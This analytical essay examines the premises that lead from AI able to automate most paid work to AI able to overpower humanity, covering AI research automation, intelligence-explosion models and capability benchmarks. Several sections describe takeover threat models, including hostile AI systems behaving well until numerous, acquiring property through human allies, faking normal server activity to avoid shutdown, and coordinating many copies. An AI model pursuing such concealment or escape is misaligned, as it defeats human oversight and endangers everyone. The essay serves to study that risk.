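# From AI that automates most work to AI that could overpower humanity: the premises in between

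## Economic transformation, strategic superiority and the premises between them

People who forecast advanced AI usually ask when machines will be able to do most of the work that humans now do for pay. People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually mean a machine that could defeat humanity in a conflict or permanently take control from it. Both groups use the terms "AGI" and "transformative AI", so a reader can easily mistake a forecast of the first machine for a forecast of the second. Software that outperforms accountants, programmers and lawyers at their jobs might also be able to defeat an army, or might soon lead to something that can, but this doesn't follow from its job performance alone. It depends on further premises about how AI research progresses, what kinds of systems companies build, and how money and skill turn into force. Any of these premises could be false even if the forecast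 about jobs is true.

*Economically transformative AI* is AI that could do most of the work people now do for pay, or that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Strategically decisive AI* is AI that could, alone or with its copies, defeat or permanently disempower humanity if someone directed it to. A *bridging premise* is any further claim an argument needs to get from the first to the second.

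### AI that could do most paid work

In a widely used economic definition, OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems could meet this definition and still be poor at the remaining tasks, which might include those that matter in a war or in building better AI.

The company has not kept to that wording. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is a different and vaguer test. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) used "AGI" without defining it, shortly after warning of a future in which a handful of companies control "superintelligence". A reader who takes these texts to describe one technology will have moved from a forecast about jobs to one about something close to strategic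 superiority, without seeing an argument for the step.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) used "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition gave three ways to qualify. AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind a majority of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages (as of 2016). It could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. Or it could drive the transition itself, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the term was never purely economic. Karnofsky also remarked that AI able to do most jobs would probably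 far surpass humans in some domains. That may well be right, but it is a small bridging premise, and he offered it as an opinion.

Readers tend to underestimate how large a change the comparison with the Industrial Revolution implies. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people took the term to mean the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars.

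Even so, the scale of a transition alone does not show who, if anyone, will be able to steer it. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) asked his audience to imagine an Englishman in 1780 who wanted industrialisation to go well for later centuries. Garfinkel doubted that this man could have done much about it. He was arguing about where philanthropists should put their effort, but his example illustrates much the same gap between the scale of a change and anyone's ability to steer it.

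### AI that could overpower humanity

Discussions of strategic superiority usually start from *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition as a technological or other lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", where "it" is the actor with the lead. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The same AI could therefore be decisive against a world without comparable systems but harmless, or at least containable, a few years later.

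The advantage needed is also large. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These cases are mostly evidence about whether a state could use AI to impose its values by morally acceptable means. An AI system without that moral restraint would have an easier task, and Mateusz accepts that AI might be able to take over civilisation without being a reliable tool of any government's foreign policy.

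Bostrom's term describes a position in the world. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes instead the kind of system that might reach it. He lists three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
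- *Agentic planning*: the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: those models are good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

Software can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans in Carlsmith's sense, but its model of the world covers only the board. A text generator that produces an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it selects its output to further some objective. Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system could work out, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

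A system can have all three properties without being strategically decisive. Carlsmith deliberately set a low standard, closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, and he notes that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening even in large numbers. The properties are the first of six premises to which he gave rough probabilities. He also says that disempowering humanity does not require economic growth to reach any particular rate.

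### Neither kind entails the other

The engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes how AI could transform an economy without any AI being able to overpower anyone. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. His standard example is a translation system, which takes in text, produces a translation and stops. It might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to translate better, yet use all its computation on the text it was given. Other services would handle every other task the same way. One might schedule freight, another design turbine blades and a third draft contracts, each without any goal that outlasts its task. Developing new services is also a service, so AI could even speed up its own improvement without a single agent directing the process.

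Such an economy would easily meet Karnofsky's detailed definition. Whether it would meet OpenAI's depends on how much weight one puts on "highly autonomous". Carlsmith takes the possibility seriously. He says that many tasks do not seem to need planning or strategic awareness, and that specialised systems may need them less. He grants that systems with all three of his properties might never become important, but argues that there are strong pressures towards them.

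Strategically decisive AI is AI that could win *if someone directed it to*, and a government or a criminal group could presumably direct many services at once. Drexler warns that AI services could empower bad actors. But in that case people supply the goal, the overall plan and the coordination between the parts, so the result may be a dangerously powerful human organisation. For the AI itself to overpower humanity, something has to bind the services together, and the ability to do every job separately does not provide that.

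In the reverse case, AI could provide strategic power before it transforms the economy. A company might train a system with extraordinary skill at strategy, hacking and persuasion, and keep it in-house. The system might need so much hardware that it would be too expensive to use in place of a bookkeeper. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* describes one very smart AI that costs a million dollars a day to run and acts as the power behind a political faction. That is $365 million a year, far more than a worker's wage but small compared with the budget of a large state. Power might also come first because a political takeover could be quicker than accelerating the world economy, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Or rival superpowers might hoard their best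 AI and keep it off the market.

Kokotajlo offers a precedent for strategic superiority coming before economic transformation. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth only really picked up around 1850. He warns against leaning on the analogy and allows that humanity could instead lose control years after growth accelerates. But a coherent scenario in which humanity loses control first is enough to show that strategic superiority does not entail prior economic transformation.

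The in-house part of this scenario is fairly realistic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that companies first use the relevant systems internally, and that AI could take over much of their research without outsiders being able to see it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public do not cover this internal use. Economic statistics would not reveal it either.

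### The seven bridging premises

If neither kind of AI entails the other, an argument from the first to the second has to add something. The main candidates are these:

1. AI that can do most paid work can also do frontier AI research, the research and engineering that produces the most capable models.
2. Once AI does that research, progress speeds itself up and soon carries AI far beyond human ability.
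3. Economic demand leads companies to build autonomous agents, systems that pursue long-term goals over many steps without approval of each one.
4. Many copies of an AI act together towards a common end.
5. Greater intelligence brings the abilities that win conflicts.
6. Software can gain physical power, through machines or through human proxies (people who act on its behalf, knowingly or not).
7. Control of economic resources becomes political and military power.

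All seven premises concern whether AI *could* overpower humanity. Why it would do so is a separate dispute about the goals that AI systems acquire in training. Rose Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, makes a similar and useful distinction. She lists capability, goal-directedness and awareness of its own situation as preconditions that a dangerous system must meet, and treats misalignment (goals that conflict with human ones) and power-seeking as further claims. Premises 3 and 4 are partly about motive, since an agent with long-term goals has something like motives. They belong with ability because a system that cannot stick to a plan for months, or whose copies cannot work together, could not carry out a takeover even if ordered to.

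AI's ability to overpower humanity deserves separate treatment from its motive, partly because the motive can come from people. Chan and colleagues worry about states and insiders with secret access to the best systems, as well as AI that escapes control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a later essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky isolates the question of ability by assuming that humans, for some strange reason, keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them. He then asks whether the attempt would succeed.

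His answer shows that the danger does not depend on all seven premises being true. Karnofsky thinks AI could win without ever becoming much smarter than people. Using a colleague's estimates of computing costs, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. With that many copies, the danger would remain even if premise 2 were false. But the argument would then depend much more on premise 4, because the copies would have to work together to use their advantage in numbers. Other premises trade off in similar ways. For example, if people put AI in charge of military drones and robots for convenience, it hardly matters whether software could have gained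 physical power by itself.

This affects how one should combine the premises' probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that six premises each have an even chance of being true, independently of one another. An argument that needs all six has about a 1.6% chance of holding. If three of them are enough for one route and the other three for a second, the chance that at least one route is open is about 23%. Real routes share premises, so neither figure estimates the actual risk, but multiplying the probabilities of all the premises together would clearly understate it.

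### Two routes

The rapid route starts with the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate this work before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and gives a large advantage to whoever automates it first. Better models would do more of the research and produce still better models. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. If each round of improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, years of progress would happen in months or less. A state with a modest lead in military research might then turn it into a decisive one.

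This route depends on premises 1, 2, 5 and 6. Wealth matters little to it, and the rest of the economy might look quite ordinary until late on. Chan and colleagues list several ways the route could stall. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. New technologies would still need experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory approval, all of which take time. Rivals might also obtain similar systems soon enough to keep any lead from becoming decisive.

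Karnofsky sketches the slow route, through the economy, in an appendix to the Cold Takes essay. Because AI is profitable, people create enormous numbers of AI systems and give them more and more to do, including high-level decisions in companies and perhaps the operation of vehicles, robots and military aircraft. He stipulates that the systems are hostile, but they mostly behave well, so their numbers and responsibilities keep growing. Humans could still attack or switch off the relatively few places that house most of the servers. To get around this, the systems would need property of their own, which human allies could buy or rent for them, or a way to fake normal activity on a company's machines while using them for other purposes.

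This route doesn't require any system to be much cleverer than a person. It relies instead on premises 3, 4 and 7, and Karnofsky calls the details speculative. It also takes longer, which should help the defenders. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues from history that general-purpose technologies transform economies and armies very gradually and unevenly, so people might have decades to notice a problem and pull back. Karnofsky is less reassured by warning signs, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. Part of his route is also fast, since the company that builds the first such AI immediately puts its copies to work on making money and on running more copies with the same hardware.

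## Whether automating most paid work includes automating frontier AI research

Measured by headcount or pay, frontier AI research is such a small share of paid work that AI could automate almost all paid work without automating that research. The companies that build the most capable models employ thousands of researchers, according to Chan and colleagues, while roughly three and a half billion people worldwide have jobs. If there are ten thousand frontier researchers, they make up about one worker in 350,000. The share is still tiny if workers are weighted by pay. If each researcher earned a million dollars a year, their combined pay would be $10 billion, or around one part in 5,000 of what the world spends on labour. An AI could therefore do 99.9% of paid work by either measure and be useless for building a better AI. An AI could also do everything a frontier researcher does and almost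 nothing else, with no visible effect on labour statistics.

Neither extreme is likely, because research shares most of its skills with other jobs. AI researchers write code, keep machines running, read results, plan projects and debate ideas with colleagues, as people in many other jobs do. The first bridging premise, that AI able to do most paid work can also do frontier AI research, therefore depends on whether research needs some skill that most jobs don't, and on how long AI takes to acquire it.

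### Which comes first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect research to be automated late. They explain why in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. They start with the 14 tasks that O\*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judge that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them. Among the five most important tasks, it would be enough for only one, standardising drug dosages and manufacturing methods. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. Erdil and Barnett then had an AI model sort the tasks of 12 research occupations by whether each needs only reasoning, complex computer use, or a person physically present, and they report the same pattern.

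They conclude that an AI can replace a researcher only if it has agency, stays coherent over long stretches of work, and can handle images and screens as well as text. Such an AI could also do most other jobs, and it would probably have taken over many routine ones earlier.

The medical scientist is a poor stand-in for an AI researcher, though, because AI research involves no tissue samples and happens almost entirely on computers. Without the physical tasks, the argument still has some force, since an AI researcher certainly needs agency and coherence, but it supports a narrower conclusion. A system with those skills could presumably replace most desk workers. Those skills alone would not let it replace nurses, cooks, farmers and builders, who do much of the world's paid work. So AI might take over frontier research before most paid work even if Erdil and Barnett are right about the skills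 that research requires.

They also argue that an AI company that wants revenue should build agents for ordinary office work. The American economy spends about 20 times more on labour in general than on research labour, and much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it.

As the previous section described, Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated first because it is digital, measurable and commercially urgent, and because AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. There are other reasons to expect this order. Frontier researchers are very well paid, so if the first capable systems are expensive to run, research is one of the few jobs where they would pay for themselves. No regulator requires a licensed human to design an experiment. Research can also succeed despite a failure rate that would be unacceptable in surgery, so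 a system that has one excellent idea in ten attempts is still valuable.

The argument about money is weaker for AI companies than for most firms. A drug company's discovery may mainly benefit its competitors and the public, but an AI developer that improves its own models gets at least a head start. Some developers have already chosen to pursue automated AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also reports that the company has reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

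Chan and colleagues' case is most open to challenge on measurability. A company can check within minutes whether new training code runs faster, but it may need months to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. This matters because developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. The method works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress has sped up and found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. It cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have accelerated. These findings support the view that a large part of AI research will be automated early, but perhaps not all of it.

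Some of the disagreement is about the difference between what AI can do and what people use it for. Erdil and Barnett mostly discuss when automation becomes feasible. An AI company can use a new system for its own research the same day, whereas hospitals, courts and small firms may take years to adopt one that could already do their work. If AI became able to do research and most desk jobs in the same year, research would still be automated first in practice.

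Whether AI automates most other work or AI research first affects how much warning people get. Erdil and Barnett expect several disruptive waves of job losses before AI transforms science, and they expect public opinion to have shifted a great deal by then. If AI automates AI research first, the most important change happens inside a few companies while most people's jobs stay much the same.

### How much ordinary work AI can do

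The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale built the Remote Labor Index, one of the more demanding tests of ordinary work, from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web design. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5% (six projects). Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

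The testers tried not to handicap the models. Each agent had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its drafts as a demanding client would. The agents still failed in fairly basic ways. When asked to design a bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured block.

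The share of remote work that AI can do may be higher or lower than the index's score of 15.8%. The index counts a project as a failure even if the AI saved a professional most of the effort, and it leans towards visual work in graphical software, which current agents handle badly. Both make AI look less useful than it is. But the index tests freelance projects, which have a brief and a clear end, unlike most jobs, and this could make AI look more useful than it is.

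Epoch AI has since tested Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, along with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Fable 5.2 and Astra lead Epoch's index of general capability, but they are evidently still some way from replacing an ordinary employee at a research organisation.

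### How much AI research AI can do

The numbers are higher inside AI companies, though they measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, so a more informative figure is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

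OpenAI's figures are broadly similar. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human effort, by OpenAI's own calculation. But over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main results of the company's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Even within one company's engineering work, performance varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

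AI is already better than people at tasks with a fixed goal and a number to improve. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the training code of a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In a more open-ended project, Claude agents worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic notes that humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and that the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

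The most quoted evidence on this subject is METR's research on *time horizons*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time people took. The AI's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance falls to one half. The horizon measures how difficult a task the AI can do, not how fast it works, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

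By this measure, progress has been very fast. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR then ran out of hard tasks and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update using much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If that rate continued until mid-2028, the horizon would reach roughly ten months of full-time work. Chan and colleagues extrapolate similarly from older data and conclude that AI could be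 completing months-long research projects by then.

A long time horizon on these tasks is weaker evidence about jobs than it looks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows the code. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them, while most real work involves other people and vaguer standards. Outside software, a time horizon may not be a meaningful measure. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI's success rate on its freelance projects did not fall as the projects took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

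The gap also appears inside the AI companies, which is more surprising because METR's tasks imitate the kind of work they do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam used the horizon for 80% success, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. He puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Critics have objected to the index he used for the extrapolation, suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and pointed out that some logged tasks may have been impossible.

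A 12-minute horizon is compatible with OpenAI's agents finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided if success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Agents would then fail one short task in five, for all sorts of reasons, and still finish nearly half of the long ones. An employer could not leave such an agent alone with anything important, but a researcher who can check the results and rerun the job would find it extremely useful. This may be the best reason to expect AI research to be automated sooner than most other work, though with people still involved.

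### The tenfold ceiling

The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research. If a project needs 100 days of work and AI does 90 of them instantly, the other ten days remain, so the project goes only ten times faster. If AI instead does its 90 days of work ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and the speedup is only about fivefold. In general, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Once AI is fast, the share of the work it can't do matters far more than any further gain in speed. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold.

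The 90% in this calculation has to be a share of working time, and it misleads when applied to code, as it often is. In a post, the AI safety group Redwood Research guesses that when AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very little value. Similarly, if an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI takes over 90% of that without using any of the engineer's time, it saves 36% of the week, and the engineer gets about 1.6 times as much done. Claude writing over 80% of Anthropic's code is therefore consistent with overall progress there speeding up by a factor of perhaps two, which is how Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) sums up METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

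The remaining work also changes as automation proceeds. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the important bottlenecks. Anthropic expects human review to be one of these bottlenecks if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. It quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Supervising the AI takes human time and gets harder as the AI does more.

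### Choosing what to work on

Deciding which problems are worth working on is the part of AI research most likely to remain unautomated. Anthropic says large gaps persist in Claude's ability to choose goals, in both research and engineering. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research activity and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI measured the amount of text its agents produced. A decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

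Anthropic has tested judgment on a smaller scale. It picked out 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave several Claude models the work up to that point and had each propose a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Proposals from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 were judged better 64% of the time.

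These figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't say they do, because every case was one where the human had chosen badly. The judge was also an AI, and AI judges can score too high. When the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and tuned it on older models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. That judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so the rise from 51% to 64% is probably more trustworthy than either number.

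The project on weak supervisors allows a more direct comparison, because the two researchers and the Claude agents worked on the same problem. The agents got much further, and Anthropic points out that they designed every experiment themselves. But this was a single project with a clear score, and the agents worked far more hours than two people can in a week, so persistence may explain as much of the result as judgment does. The result suggests only that AI can choose useful experiments once someone has set the question.

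AI still seems unable to choose research questions well. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is very close to real frontier research, since someone has to decide what is worth measuring before anybody can improve it. The skill is also hard to train. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and success in choosing a new research direction is both.

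Anthropic has two answers to the worry that this remainder is what matters most. The first is that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling systems up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This account of the history is plausible, but it understates how much judgment the routine work requires. Someone has to decide which of a hundred small improvements go into a training run that will occupy much of a company's hardware for months, and a bad decision is expensive.

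The other answer is that research could speed up a great deal even if AI lacks good taste. Anthropic argues that if setting directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work, people can spend most of their time on that and leave the rest to Claude. If the share were 5%, research could speed up at most twentyfold, which would fit two decades of progress at the old pace into one year. This assumes that AI would do its share of the work almost instantly and that experiments would not have to wait for computing hardware. Because the company's existing staff would willingly supply the missing judgment, AI could advance far along the rapid route to strategic superiority before it learned to choose its own research problems.

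## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

If AI took over all the research at a frontier company, progress would almost certainly speed up sharply, because the company would have far more researchers than it could hire. But that speedup might happen only once. The second bridging premise claims that research would keep speeding itself up, which requires each round of improvements to make the next one arrive sooner.

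Most of the debate is about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI progress keeps accelerating itself through better software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Software here includes algorithms and training data as well as code. Better chips would help too, but they take years to design, manufacture and install.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company's AI researchers find a way to run the same AI with half the *compute* (computing hardware, and the processing done on it). The company can now run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already owns, and all of them can look for the next such improvement. That one will be harder to find, because the easier ideas were found first. If it takes 1.8 times as much work, the doubled workforce finds it in 90% of the time the first one took, and progress accelerates. If it takes 2.4 times as much work, the search takes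 20% longer than the first, and progress slows even though AI is still improving itself.

Chan and colleagues express this with a formula that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- *A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from a fixed amount of compute, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves.
- *E* is research effort, counted in human researchers or their equivalent.
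- *λ* (lambda) is how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, A^(−β) × E^λ. While humans do the research, *E* rises only as fast as companies hire. After full automation, the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency, so E = kA for some constant *k*, and the growth rate becomes k^λ × A^(λ − β). This rises with *A* only if *λ* is larger than *β*. Long-run progress therefore depends on the ratio r = λ/β, which researchers call the *returns to research effort*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

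Researchers can estimate *r* before AI research is fully automated. Under the formula, when research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as effort. So *r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

After full automation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. With no penalty for parallel work (λ = 1), this simplifies to 2^(1/r − 1), which is about 0.89 when *r* is 1.2 and about 1.19 when *r* is 0.8. These factors compound. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about three years when *r* is 1.2 and over twelve years when *r* is 0.8, compared with five years at a constant pace.

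The formula can't hold indefinitely, because with *r* at 1.2 in this example, it gives infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. It is more useful to ask how long *r* could stay above 1 in a real company.

### Estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast software efficiency had doubled in several fields of AI with how fast research inputs had grown. Their estimates of *r* ranged from about 1 to 4, and they argued that progress could well accelerate after full automation.

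Davidson and Thomas Houlden then built a fuller model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with computer vision, the field with the best data, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They double this figure because more efficient training also produces smarter AI, which they consider more valuable than extra copies, and raise it to 4 to allow for improvements made after the main training run. Then they reduce it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains that come with each larger generation of hardware, and to 1.2 because ideas will have become harder to find by the time full automation arrives. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Several of these adjustments are partly guesswork, and each changes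 the figure by more than the gap between 1.2 and 1.

The model also starts with a jump in the speed of software progress. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. It expects software progress to become only about eight times faster (range 2 to 32), because the compute for experiments stays the same and many of the AIs would get in each other's way. After running the model many times with values drawn from its ranges, Forethought gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. For scale, three years separated GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

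The initial jump affects these results more than the acceleration does. At Forethought's median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, so progress barely accelerates. If *r* were 0.8 throughout and the other values stayed at their medians, software efficiency would still double about 19 times in the first year, whereas Forethought estimates that it has recently doubled four times a year. So AI could make several years of progress in one year even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself. The risk of a sudden loss of control might be just as high in that year as at the start of a true explosion.

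Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field. Their central values of *r*, on which Chan and colleagues rely, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and language models are the only one of the three fields whose whole interval lies above 1.

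Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas from elsewhere. For example, language models depend on residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network that came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's staff numbers and compute spending since late 2022. In natural logarithms, software efficiency grew by 1.1 a year (about threefold), staff by 0.85 and compute by 1.3. With compute weighted at two thirds, total inputs grew by about 1.15 a year, which puts *r* at roughly 0.96. This method also leaves out the academic research that OpenAI's staff built on. Ho and Whitfill think that including academia would probably raise *r*, since academic inputs have grown more slowly.

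Chan and colleagues calculate how fast an explosion would be by averaging the paper-based results, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and if the first takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is hard to believe because the usual concern is that added researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either estimate alone.

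The year and a half depends heavily on this value, so *r* alone is a poor guide to speed. With the same *r* but λ = 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months. With an exponent of 0.3, which is Forethought's median after allowing for duplicated effort and the need for compute, it takes about six years. The six-year figure is not Forethought's forecast, which also includes the initial jump.

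These estimates are also not fully independent. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, and the papers use several of the same measurements of software progress.

### Whether compute would become the bottleneck

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. A software intelligence explosion would, by definition, have to happen without more compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of a lab's research spending. In a standard economic model where extra labour always helps but never fully makes up for missing compute, that share cuts *r* to a third of its former value when only labour grows. All their central estimates of *r* then fall below 1.

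Forethought adjusts much less for compute no longer growing, lowering its figure only from 4 to 3. If it divided by three at that step and kept the rest of its method, its final median would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. So much of the disagreement over whether an explosion is likely is about how far clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

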